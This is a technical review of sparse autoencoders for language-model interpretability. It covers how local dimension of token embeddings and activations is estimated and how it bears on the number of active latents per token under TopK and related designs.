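# Local dimension and the number of active latents per token in sparse autoencoders

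## Sparse autoencoders, active latents and local dimension

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that a person can understand. SAEs are used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what goes on inside trained networks. Researchers first applied them to small language models in 2023. By 2024, OpenAI had trained one with 16 million hidden units on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind had released more than 400 for its Gemma 2 models. Whoever trains an SAE has to decide, directly or indirectly, how many parts it may use to describe one piece of text. The simplest choice is to use the same number for all text, but this is hard to defend if some pieces of text need many more parts than others.

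### Activations as sums of directions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the token's activation. Most of the SAEs discussed here use activations from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model on which many groups test SAEs, has 26 layers. Its activations are 2,304 numbers long (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2024, *Gemma 2*), so each one is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions.

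The individual numbers in an activation vector tend to be hard to interpret. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) cites a neuron (a single hidden unit) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call this polysemanticity. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space that mixes many neurons. A space of 2,304 dimensions holds only 2,304 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly so. Features can therefore share the space with little interference as long as only a few are present at any one token.

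On this view an activation is approximately a weighted sum,

$$x \approx b + a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_s f_s,$$

where $b$ is a constant offset, the $f_i$ are the directions of the features present at this token, and the $a_i$ are their strengths. The activation for "Paris" might contain a direction for cities, one for France and one for capitalised words. Nothing guarantees that all of an activation breaks up like this. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper that accompanied Google DeepMind's SAEs, claim only that several lines of evidence point to it for a significant fraction of activations.

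### The encoder, the decoder and the TopK rule

An SAE tries to recover the directions and the strengths from activations alone, without labels. It has two steps. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, the OpenAI work on GPT-4, the standard version is

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

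The first equation is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ from the activation, multiplies the result by a matrix, adds a second offset, and applies ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The output $z$ has one entry per hidden unit, or latent. A typical SAE for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 latents, about seven times the number of entries in the activation. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one latent's direction, and the decoder sums these columns, weighted by their entries in $z$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The full set of columns is the dictionary.

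A latent is something the SAE has learned, and a feature is something the language model represents. Earlier papers used "feature" for both. Lieberum and colleagues separated the terms because a latent may match a whole feature, part of one, or none.

Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up the entries of $z$, so it increases with any latent activity. Shu and colleagues note that without some constraint of this kind, the SAE could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. Most designs also fix the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ at length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the entries of $z$ and lengthening the columns to compensate.

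The L1 penalty has two drawbacks. It pulls every active value towards zero, even those of latents that belong in the sum, so reconstructions are too small. It also controls the number of active latents only indirectly, through the constant $\lambda$, so a designer who wants 40 per token has to train several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ and see which comes closest.

Gao and colleagues avoided both by taking up a rule that Makhzani and Frey had proposed in 2013. The TopK encoder is

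$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big),$$

where TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an SAE had six latents, with scores of 4.1, 0.3, 2.2, −1.0, 0.9 and 3.0 for some token. With $k = 3$ the encoder would output 4.1, 0, 2.2, 0, 0 and 3.0. The loss is then just the reconstruction loss, since the rule itself limits how many latents can be active. At the same number of active latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version, and that the gap widened as dictionaries grew.

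A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of active latents. Under the L1 penalty, this number could vary between tokens, depending on how many scores were above zero.

### Measuring sparsity and quality

The active-latent count of a token is the number of non-zero entries in its $z$, and the set of latents behind those entries is the token's support. L0 is the active-latent count averaged over many tokens:

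$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert z(x) \rVert_0\big].$$

For a TopK SAE, the number of active latents on a token, the average over tokens and $k$ are nearly always equal. They can differ when $k$ is large, because most implementations also apply ReLU and a token may have fewer than $k$ positive scores. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) observed this in *AdaptiveK* at $k = 640$ on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model than Gemma-2-2B. For $k$ between 20 and 320, the number of active latents matched $k$ exactly.

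For other designs, L0 is only an average, and the number of active latents can vary widely between tokens. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports an L0 of 124.7 for one Gemma Scope SAE with 16,384 latents, for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. A latent in this SAE is active when its score passes a learned threshold, so the number of active latents on each token is not fixed at about 125.

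Reconstruction quality has a family of measures, and the papers in this field use slightly different ones. The normalized error divides the SAE's mean squared error by the error of a trivial guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$ for every token:

$$\text{normalized error} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}.$$

Lieberum and colleagues call the same ratio the fraction of variance unexplained. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is one minus this ratio. An SAE that does no better than the trivial guess has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. Comparing values across papers takes some care because Gao and colleagues rescale each activation to length one before computing errors, whereas Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations by a single constant, which gives more weight to tokens with long activation vectors.

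Neither number shows whether the lost part of the activation mattered to the language model. To find out, researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and let the remaining layers carry on from there. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, nearly always rises. The size of the rise is the SAE's downstream cost:

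$$\Delta = H^{*} - H_{\text{orig}},$$

with $H^{*}$ the loss after the substitution and $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the untouched model. This was the primary measure for Lieberum and colleagues, and their results show why FVE cannot replace it. SAEs for the residual stream had roughly the same unexplained variance as SAEs for the outputs of individual sub-layers, yet they raised the loss by more. The likely reason, they think, is that everything a layer passes to later layers goes through the residual stream, so a small error there reaches the whole rest of the computation.

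Some papers turn the rise into a percentage called loss recovered. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark that compares over 200 SAEs, define it as

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_0$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. The trouble is the baseline. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model so thoroughly that even a poor SAE recovers most of the damage. Gao and colleagues give a striking case. Their largest SAE scores 98.2% on this kind of measure, but with its reconstructions in place GPT-4 predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

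All of these measures reward accurate reconstruction, but an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately at a low L0 without being useful. An infinitely wide SAE could assign a separate latent to every possible activation. It would reach an L0 of 1 and zero error, but we would learn nothing about the model from it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat the trade-off between L0 and error as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

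### Local dimension and strata

The local dimension of a shape at a given point is the number of independent directions in which one can move from that point while staying on the shape. For example, a thin wire might curve through a room and end on a sheet of paper hanging in mid-air. Every point on the wire and the paper has three coordinates, because the room has three dimensions. But a bead on the wire can move only forwards and backwards, so the local dimension there is one. On the paper, the bead can also move sideways, so the local dimension is two.

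Suppose one end of a wire touches a sheet of paper. Together they form a stratified space, which is made up of strata, regions that each have one local dimension throughout. The wire without its end point is a stratum of dimension one, and the paper without the point of contact is a stratum of dimension two. The point of contact belongs to neither, because its surroundings look like a line on one side and a surface on the other, so it forms its own stratum of dimension zero. A manifold has a single local dimension everywhere and no such joins. *The structure of the token space for large language models* (2024) argues that tokens lie on a stratified manifold and not on a single low-dimensional manifold.

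Researchers can't see the shape of data in 2,304 dimensions, so they estimate local dimension by counting neighbours. Doubling the radius of a ball around a point on the wire doubles the amount of wire inside it, while doing the same on the paper quadruples the amount of paper. On a region of dimension $d$, the volume inside a ball of radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$, so the logarithm of the volume plotted against the logarithm of the radius has slope $d$. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) bases its tests on this relationship. For a point on the wire close to the paper, the slope starts at one and steepens once the ball is large enough to reach the paper. With real data, researchers use the number of neighbours in place of the volume, and the estimate depends on the range of radii they choose. A ball that is too small contains too few points, and one that is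 too large mixes strata or includes regions that only bend back towards the starting point.

### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

The length of the activation vector belongs to the language model's design and is the same for every token. In Gemma-2-2B it is 2,304.

Local dimension is a property of the activations themselves, and it can be far smaller than the length of the vector. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* (2025) reports that, for one language model with a vocabulary of 32,016 tokens, the token embeddings are vectors of 4,096 numbers but their strata all have dimension 14 or less. Token embeddings are the fixed vectors that a model looks up before its first layer. Activations deeper in the network also depend on the surrounding text, so the figure of 14 does not carry over to them.

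The number of active latents per token is a property of the SAE. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with target L0 values (active latents per token) of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 20 active latents are about 0.1% of the total and 320 are about 2%. An L0 of 320 is also about a seventh of the number of entries in the activation vector. Gao and colleagues observe that reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$, the number of active latents, approaches the number of entries in the activation, so $k$ has to stay well below that number for the SAE to be worth training.

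Local dimension and the number of active latents are worth studying together because they are equal in the simplest case. If 20 features are present at a token and at its neighbours, their directions are independent, and each strength varies freely, then the activations fill a 20-dimensional patch, and an SAE with one latent per feature needs exactly 20 of them. If ten more features are always present in that region at a constant strength, they shift the patch without adding directions. The local dimension stays at 20, but the SAE now needs 30 latents, unless its constant offset happens to absorb the shift. Curvature can also cause a mismatch. If activations lie on a circle around the origin, the local dimension is one, but no single latent can trace the circle. The SAE has to combine two latents at most points or use many latents that each cover a short arc. Local dimension is therefore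 only a rough guide to how many latents a token needs, though a difference in local dimension between two tokens is a reason to expect a difference in the right count.

A TopK SAE uses the same number of latents, $k$, for every token, so a full stop gets as many as a technical term in a physics paper. Fixing $k$ makes L0 exact and SAEs easy to compare, and the practice has lasted. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) still uses SAEBench's TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B as baselines, each with its own fixed $k$ between 40 and 640. Gao and colleagues listed forcing exactly $k$ latents on every token first among the limitations of their method. They called it "likely suboptimal" and would have preferred to constrain only the average. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) later introduced an SAE along those lines. If activations vary in five directions around some tokens and in fifty around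 others, one value of $k$ seems unlikely to suit both.

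## How local dimension differs between tokens

Most measurements of local dimension in language models use token embeddings because they are the easiest vectors to study. A model has one embedding for each vocabulary entry, so researchers can compute the distance between every pair, whereas every token in every text produces a new mid-layer activation. SAE designers mostly work with mid-layer activations, but there is less evidence about these, and it is harder to interpret.

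### Counting neighbours

Take one vector, draw a ball around it and count the other vectors inside. If the ball holds 10 vectors at radius 1 and 80 at radius 2, doubling the radius has multiplied the count by 8. Since 8 is 2³, the local dimension is 3. In general, with $N(r)$ for the number of neighbours within radius $r$,

$$d \approx \frac{\log N(2r) - \log N(r)}{\log 2}.$$

Now suppose the count only doubles, from 80 to 160, between radius 2 and radius 4. The dimension at that scale is 1. The vector sits in something like a thick cable, which is three-dimensional up close and one-dimensional further out.

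Michael Robinson and his co-authors use many distances instead of two. In *The structure of the token space for large language models*, they sorted the distances from each token to all the others, so that the tenth distance is the radius of a ball that holds ten tokens. They then plotted the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius, fitted a straight line, and took its slope as the token's dimension. They fitted only a middle stretch of the curve, to leave out balls that are too small or too large, and found that the right stretch "depends delicately" on the individual curve. On shapes of known dimension, the estimates were slightly low, with medians of 0.96 to 0.98 for a circle (dimension 1) and 1.90 to 1.97 for a sphere and a disk (dimension 2).

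Those shapes have one or two dimensions, and the distances the method relies on vary much less when there are many. At a slope of 50, increasing a ball's radius by only 24% would take it from containing one token to containing GPT-2's entire vocabulary of 50,257. At a slope of 400, an increase of under 3% would be enough. A high estimate therefore depends on tiny differences between distances, and anything that disturbs those differences can change it a great deal.

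Other estimators need only the closest neighbours. TwoNN takes the ratio $\mu$ of the distance to a vector's second neighbour and the distance to its first, and pools the ratios of $n$ vectors:

$$\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_i \ln \mu_i}.$$

In a space of few dimensions the second neighbour is usually a good deal further away than the first. In a space of many dimensions the two are almost level. If second neighbours are typically 10% further away, the formula gives a dimension of about 10, and if they are 1% further away it gives about 100. The Levina–Bickel estimator extends the idea to $k$ neighbours at distances $d_1, \dots, d_k$ and gives one value per vector:

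$$\hat d = \frac{k-1}{\ln(d_k/d_1) + \ln(d_k/d_2) + \dots + \ln(d_k/d_{k-1})}.$$

*Measuring Intrinsic Dimension of Token Embeddings* (2025) takes the harmonic mean of these values to get one figure for a whole set of vectors. This figure is 24.8 for GloVe and Word2Vec and 13.2 for FastText, three older sets of word vectors, compared with 130.3 for random vectors.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) estimates local dimension without distance ratios. It takes a token's 1,200 nearest neighbours and counts how many principal components (independent directions, ordered by how much the data vary along them) are needed to explain 95% of their variance. The count changes with the number of neighbours and the variance threshold, but the pattern across tokens is more stable. In GPT-2 Medium, tokens with low dimension have neighbours of related meaning, while tokens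 with high dimension have more miscellaneous ones. This suggests that an estimator's ranking of tokens is more reliable than the values it gives them.

### Strata in token embeddings

In the 2024 study, Robinson and his co-authors estimated a dimension for every token of GPT-2, whose embeddings are 768 numbers long, and of Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B, whose embeddings are 4,096 numbers long. Many of GPT-2's curves had a knee, where one straight segment meets another of different slope. GPT-2's tokens without digits had a median dimension of 498, and its 1,694 tokens with digits had a median of 15.8. The medians were 10.5 and 6.8 in Llemma-7B, and 5.6 and 2.8 in Mistral-7B, but those two vocabularies contain only 44 and 31 tokens with digits, nearly half of them isolated points of dimension zero. GPT-2 also had a cluster of low-dimensional tokens without digits, mostly whole words about dates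 and current events. Word fragments became more common as the dimension rose. In the other two models, non-printing characters formed a small low-dimensional region.

One token can also have two local dimensions, one at small radii and another at larger radii. *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts* found this at most tokens of Llemma-7B. For example, around the token for a closing brace at the start of a word, the number of neighbours rises almost vertically at a radius of about 1.2, which corresponds to a very high dimension, and much more gently beyond it. Robinson and his co-authors call the dimension at small radii the fiber and the one at larger radii the base, which is typically between 5 and 10. They interpret the base as the real variation in meaning, and the fiber as mostly noise and model uncertainty.

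They have some evidence for this reading. They gave Llemma-7B each of its 32,016 tokens as a prompt and recorded the three highest next-token probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response, which gave 90 numbers per token. The local dimension of these points matched the base dimension of the original embeddings and not the fiber dimension, so the small-scale variation seems to have little effect on the model's output. The coarser scale is probably more relevant for SAEs too. An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and variation much smaller than its typical error can't have much effect on how many latents it needs.

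*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (NeurIPS 2025) turned the observation about knees into a statistical test. On a manifold that is not too curved, the slope stays constant as the ball grows, so a significant change in slope is evidence against the manifold hypothesis. Robinson, Dey and Chiang also wanted to allow for thickened surfaces like the cable, which they modeled as fiber bundles, spaces in which every point of a base carries a similar fiber. As the ball outgrows the fibers, the slope can fall but cannot rise, so the test also rejects the fiber bundle model if the slope rises significantly. A rise means the ball has reached a region with more dimensions than the one where it started. They used a p-value cutoff of 10⁻³.

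| Model | Tokens | Tokens rejecting a manifold | Tokens rejecting a fiber bundle | Median dimension, small radii | Median dimension, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 | 389 | 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 | 4,096 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 | 48 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 108 | 5 |

Robinson, Dey and Chiang's test rejects the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand, and these counts are weaker evidence than they look. Without a correction for testing thousands of tokens, a cutoff of 10⁻³ would flag about 50 tokens in GPT-2 and 32 in Llemma-7B by chance. They state that their p-values account for multiple testing. The smallest, around 10⁻⁸, are much too small to attribute to chance, but the many just under the cutoff are less convincing.

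The rejected tokens in GPT-2 are mostly ones that can only start a word, such as "nuance" and "laughable". Several tokens where the fiber bundle hypothesis is rejected have two meanings or grammatical roles, such as "affect" in GPT-2 and "monitor" in Mistral-7B, which fits an older idea that words with several meanings sit at irregular points. The paper describes Pythia's rejected tokens as nearly all fragments, but its list includes "psychotic", "Hebrew" and "chairman". Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B share a vocabulary but have different rejected tokens, so the irregularities depend on training as well as language.

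Rejecting a token does not identify the kind of irregularity there. The test assumes a limit on how sharply the space curves, which Robinson, Dey and Chiang set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. A rejected token may therefore lie on a smooth surface that curves more sharply than this limit, and a token that passes may still sit at a join. The spread of dimensions across tokens is a better argument against a single manifold. In GPT-2, the middle half of tokens have dimensions from 20 to 531 at small radii and from 8 to 32 at larger ones.

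### How short vectors inflate the estimates

Some of that spread is an artefact. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, reports that many embedding tables contain unusually short vectors close to the origin. In high dimensions, two vectors of ordinary length $\rho$ pointing in unrelated directions are about $\rho\sqrt{2}$ apart, but each is only about $\rho$ from anything near the origin. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore the short vectors, all at nearly the same distance. The ratio of the second-neighbour distance to the first is then close to 1, which sharply raises the estimated dimension.

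Quemy removed the shortest tenth of GPT-2's embeddings and reran Robinson's released test on a sample of 4,000 tokens. At small radii, the median dimension fell from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At larger radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57, because the distant neighbours were not short vectors. The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for three tokens before the removal and two afterwards. The irregularity of these few tokens therefore has some other cause, which Quemy does not identify.

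Using the Levina–Bickel estimator, Quemy found that the removed tokens had a low median dimension of 14 and that 93.5% of the remaining tokens got a lower estimate than before, so the drop did not come from deleting high-dimensional tokens. Scaling all vectors to the same length, without removing any, lowered the median by the same amount.

The same correction removed an apparent trend with model size. In the Pythia family, the estimated dimension of the whole embedding table had risen from 27 in the 160-million-parameter model to 122 in the 12-billion one. Without the short vectors, every size gave a value between about 10 and 17. Quemy did not test Llemma-7B or Mistral-7B, but a hub would also explain why the 2024 study found the nearest 100 to 150 tokens all equally far from a typical token. Robinson and his co-authors had suspected rounding. Equidistant neighbours make the curve vertical,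 which is presumably why the small-radius estimate for Llemma-7B equals the number of coordinates in its vectors.

The figures in the hundreds, including the 498 for GPT-2's tokens without digits, should therefore probably be set aside. The larger-radius medians of 5 to 14 are more reliable. It is less clear whether the dimension still differs much between tokens after the correction. Quemy also split each table into regions of up to 800 tokens, and after the short vectors were removed, the regions' estimates came within about 10% of the value for the whole table. This is evidence against strata that fill large parts of the table, but an average over hundreds of tokens would hide differences between individual ones.

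### From embeddings to activations

None of these numbers describes the mid-layer activations on which most SAEs train, since those also depend on the surrounding text. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* does contain a theorem that, for generic transformers, irregularities in the embeddings persist into the output if the embeddings lie inside a manifold whose dimension is less than half the length of the vectors and enough output tokens are collected. With the small-radius medians, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B meet the dimension condition. GPT-2 and Llemma-7B do not. For GPT-2, twice the median of 389 is 778, and its vectors have 768 entries. With the larger-radius medians, all four models meet the condition.

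"Generic" here is a mathematical term that excludes exceptional cases, and a particular trained model might be one of them. The theorem concerns whether the overall shape of the space is preserved. It does not give the local dimension at any layer or establish whether activations vary in more directions around one token than around another.

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, measured activations directly, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried standard estimators first and found them either too expensive or prone to level off, so they defined their own. They took passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and gathered the activations at one position, say the hundredth token of every passage. After scaling each activation to length one, they computed the cosine similarity of every pair, squared it and averaged. The inverse of that average is their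 intrinsic dimension. For $M$ activations with a matrix of similarities $G_t$ at position $t$,

$$\hat d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{M^2 - M}{\lVert G_t\rVert_F^2 - M},$$

where $\lVert G_t\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared similarities, and subtracting $M$ removes the similarity of each activation with itself.

A simple example shows why this estimate counts directions. Suppose each activation points along one of four perpendicular directions, chosen at random with equal probability. Two activations have a squared similarity of 1 if they share a direction, which happens a quarter of the time, and 0 otherwise. The average is 1/4, so the estimate, its reciprocal, is 4. If 70% of the activations instead point along the first direction and 10% along each of the others, the average is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52 and the estimate drops to about 1.9. The estimate is an effective rank, which gives less weight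 to directions that few activations point along.

In both models the estimate rose steadily with position in the text. Lubana and colleagues compared this with a stationary surrogate, a version of the data with no order in time, which they built by shuffling the positions within each passage. Its estimate stayed nearly flat, as expected, because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of early and late activations. The surrogate is still a useful control because it has the same number of activations from the same passages, so an artefact of sample size would have affected both curves. Lubana and colleagues conclude that activations become "denser" as a text goes on and that the number of concepts needed to explain them varies with context. They use the result to motivate Temporal Feature Analysis, their alternative to standard SAEs.

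The estimate does rise with position, but that alone does not support a conclusion about individual activations. Suppose every activation in a model contains exactly one feature. At position 10, the passages have had little room to diverge, and their activations share 10 equally common features. At position 500, the subjects differ widely, and the activations are spread over 500 features. The estimate would rise from 10 to 500, yet an SAE would need one latent per token at both positions. The estimate measures how activations vary across texts at one position, whereas local dimension concerns how they vary near one activation, and the active-latent count concerns what a single activation contains. All three may well grow together, since later tokens have more context to represent, but the estimator cannot distinguish that from passages becoming less alike.

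The formula also does not subtract the average activation, so a component that all activations share makes every pair look more similar and pulls the estimate down towards 1. If that component is relatively larger at early positions, part of the rise would come from its relative decline at later positions.

A measurement closer to what an SAE designer needs would give one local dimension for each activation in context. *Less is More* (2025) describes a way to do this. It runs a model on text from a corpus, collects the vectors of all tokens and randomly samples $N$ of them. For each sampled vector, it finds the $L$ nearest neighbours in the sample and applies TwoNN to that neighbourhood alone. This gives $N$ local dimensions, one per sampled token, which someone could in principle compare with the number of latents an SAE activates on the same tokens.

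With a larger $L$, the estimate covers a wider region and may mix strata. A larger $N$ brings the nearest neighbours closer, so the estimate describes a finer scale. In embeddings, the fine and coarse scales gave very different values. TwoNN also assumes that the vectors are spread about evenly out to the second neighbour, and a hub of short vectors breaks that assumption. It is not yet known whether activations inside a model have such hubs. Quemy lists following the short embeddings through the residual stream as future work.

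## What a fixed number of latents does to simple and complex tokens

Suppose that every feature has strength 1, feature directions are orthogonal, and the dictionary has one latent per feature. Half of the tokens are simple, with 2 active features, and half are complex, with 8. The average is 5, so the designer sets $k = 5$. A simple token has 3 more latents than it needs, and its error is 0. A complex token has 3 too few, so its reconstruction lacks 3 features. These are orthogonal and have length 1, so the squared error is 3. The mean squared error over all tokens is 1.5.

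The mean squared length of the activations is 5, so a fixed $k$ of 5 loses 30% of it. If the tokens could share a budget that averaged 5, the simple ones would use 2 latents, the complex ones would use 8, and the SAE would lose nothing. L0 is the same in both cases, and the whole loss comes from how the slots are distributed. Other fixed values only trade one problem for the other:

| Rule | Surplus slots, simple token | Missing features, complex token | Mean squared error | L0 |
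|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 2$ | 0 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| $k = 5$ | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 5 |
| $k = 8$ | 6 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Shared budget, average 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoftSAE* that using a single $k$ for all inputs adds noise to the description of simple inputs and drops structure from complex ones. They expect the right number of active latents to follow the local dimension of the activations.

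### Tests on synthetic and real activations

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) generated five clusters of points in a 128-dimensional space, each representing one concept. The clusters had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and similar total variance, spread evenly over each cluster's dimensions. The researchers then trained TopK SAEs with various values of $k$ and measured the error on each cluster as a fraction of that cluster's variance.

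The error on a cluster fell below 20% only once $k$ exceeded the cluster's dimension. A $k$ of 8 was enough for the six-dimensional cluster but far too small for the 126-dimensional one. ReLU SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which give each latent a learned threshold) can vary how many latents are active from token to token. They used more latents on the higher-dimensional clusters and kept the error below 20% on nearly all of them across a wide range of settings.

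In theory, TopK should have needed fewer latents. If a dictionary had a pair of opposite latents for every axis of a cluster, the SAE could choose the axes along which each point lies furthest from the center. For Gaussian data in many dimensions, the largest third of the coordinates carries about 80% of the variance, so a $k$ of about a third of the dimension would be enough. The trained SAEs needed three times that, perhaps because the encoder has to pick out the right axes with a single matrix multiplication and the five clusters have to share one dictionary. These SAEs began to work well when $k$ reached the dimension, but geometry doesn't require a $k$ that large.

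Hindupur and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English grammar. Its activations clustered by part of speech, and the clusters differed in effective dimension, measured as the number of directions that capture 99% of the variance. TopK SAEs needed a different $k$ for each part of speech to bring the error below 5%.

The penalty looks much smaller in a real language model. Stępień and colleagues compared TopK with BatchTopK, which fixes only the average count over a batch of tokens, on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At a target of 20 latents, TopK had an FVE of 0.828 and BatchTopK 0.831. Both had an FVE of 0.857 at a target of 40 and 0.882 at a target of 80, although BatchTopK used slightly fewer latents (38.3 and 75.6). Bussmann and colleagues report a consistent advantage for BatchTopK on the same model, so letting the count vary probably helps, but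 the gain is far below 30%.

One reason may be that the example gives every feature the same strength. If the eight features of a complex token instead had strengths 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/128, an SAE with $k = 5$ would still lose three of them, but those three would account for only about 0.1% of the activation's squared length. The synthetic clusters are close to the worst case for a fixed $k$ because their variance is spread evenly over all dimensions. If strengths in real activations fall off steeply, a fixed $k$ can drop many features from complex tokens with little effect on FVE. Those features may still matter to the language model, but FVE does not measure this.

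### What surplus slots do

In the worked example, the surplus slots do no harm because absent features score exactly zero and so add nothing to the reconstruction. In trained SAEs, however, Gao and colleagues report that the $k$ largest scores are almost always positive at reasonable values of $k$, so a simple token's surplus slots go to the latents with the next-highest scores.

Training still uses the extra latents on a simple token, because the TopK loss contains only the reconstruction error, and activating any latent that reduces this error lowers the loss. The remaining error may consist of faint features, which are useful to capture, or of noise. Two latents can also share one feature. If a feature has strength 1 and two latents point in almost the same direction, values of 0.6 and 0.4 reconstruct it about as well as a single value of 1, and someone reading the support would count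 one feature as two. Gao and colleagues list among the benefits of TopK that it sets small activations to zero, which makes latents easier to interpret. That benefit is weakest on simple tokens, where small activations are kept because they are among the k largest.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the effects of too many or too few active latents in a toy model. They built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and flat disks, and placed each in its own small subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They generated activations by summing a few points from different shapes, then trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at a range of values of $k$. They measured how well each SAE could reconstruct a shape from only as many latents as the shape's subspace has dimensions. Reconstruction was best near $k = 4$ and worse at lower and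 higher values.

When $k$ was small, the SAE shattered the shapes, using different latents for different parts of the same shape. When $k$ was large, many redundant latents fired at every point and each became less specific, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reports that TopK SAEs fail to learn the correct features in very small toy models if $k$ is too large for the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found that SAEs mix correlated features together when L0 is either too low or too high. These experiments all changed the number of active latents for every input at once. A single dictionary with too many active latents on some tokens and too few on others would probably show both problems, but the experiments did not test this directly.

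### Nearby activations with different supports

When an SAE uses too few latents per token, activations that lie close together can also have different supports, meaning different sets of active latents. Lubana and colleagues call this support switching. In Proposition 4.2, they consider activations on a smooth surface of local dimension $m$ near a point $x$, and an SAE that reconstructs them with low error using $k$ latents each. They state that if $k \le m$, some neighbourhood of $x$ contains two activations with different supports.

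The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose that the support never changes around $x$, so that the SAE uses the same $k$ latents for every activation there.
2. The decoder can then vary only $k$ strengths. Every reconstruction is the constant offset plus a weighted sum of the same $k$ directions, so the reconstructions lie in a flat region of at most $k$ dimensions.
3. The activations vary in $m$ directions. If $m$ is larger than $k$, the reconstructions cannot follow them in at least one direction.
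4. An activation that lies far enough out in that direction has a large error. This contradicts the assumption of low error, so the support must change somewhere.

If $k = 1$ and the activations are spread over a flat sheet, each latent can reconstruct only points along a line, so the SAE has to cover the sheet with many lines and switch between them.

Step 3 requires $k < m$. The paper's main text states the proposition for $k \le m$, but the appendix restates it for $k < m$, and the proof covers only that version. The claim can be false when $k = m$. Suppose the same five orthogonal features are present throughout a region, their strengths vary independently between 0.5 and 1.5, and the SAE has one latent for each feature. The local dimension is 5. With $k = 5$, the same five latents reconstruct every activation exactly, and the support never changes.

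The support can change even when $k = m$. A circle centred on the SAE's offset has local dimension 1, but an SAE with $k = 1$ has to switch latents as the activation moves around it. The flat region that $k$ latents can reach always passes through the offset, and at $k = m$ the support can stay fixed only if that region contains the activations or comes close enough to them.

The proof shows that the support switches within some neighbourhood of an activation, but that neighbourhood may be large if large reconstruction errors are allowed. If the active latents cannot represent changes in one direction, moving 0.1 in that direction from a perfectly reconstructed activation gives an error of about 0.1. If errors up to 0.3 are allowed, the SAE can therefore keep the same support across a strip 0.6 wide.

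Beyond that distance, switching can give two passages with similar activations different lists of active latents, so someone comparing the lists would overestimate how much the passages differ. Lubana and colleagues expect this to become more common later in a text, as activations become denser. This is a conjecture, because their measurements do not establish that local dimension rises with position.

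### From support switching to feature splitting

Lubana and colleagues connect support switching to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one feature among several latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example that an SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses the general category.

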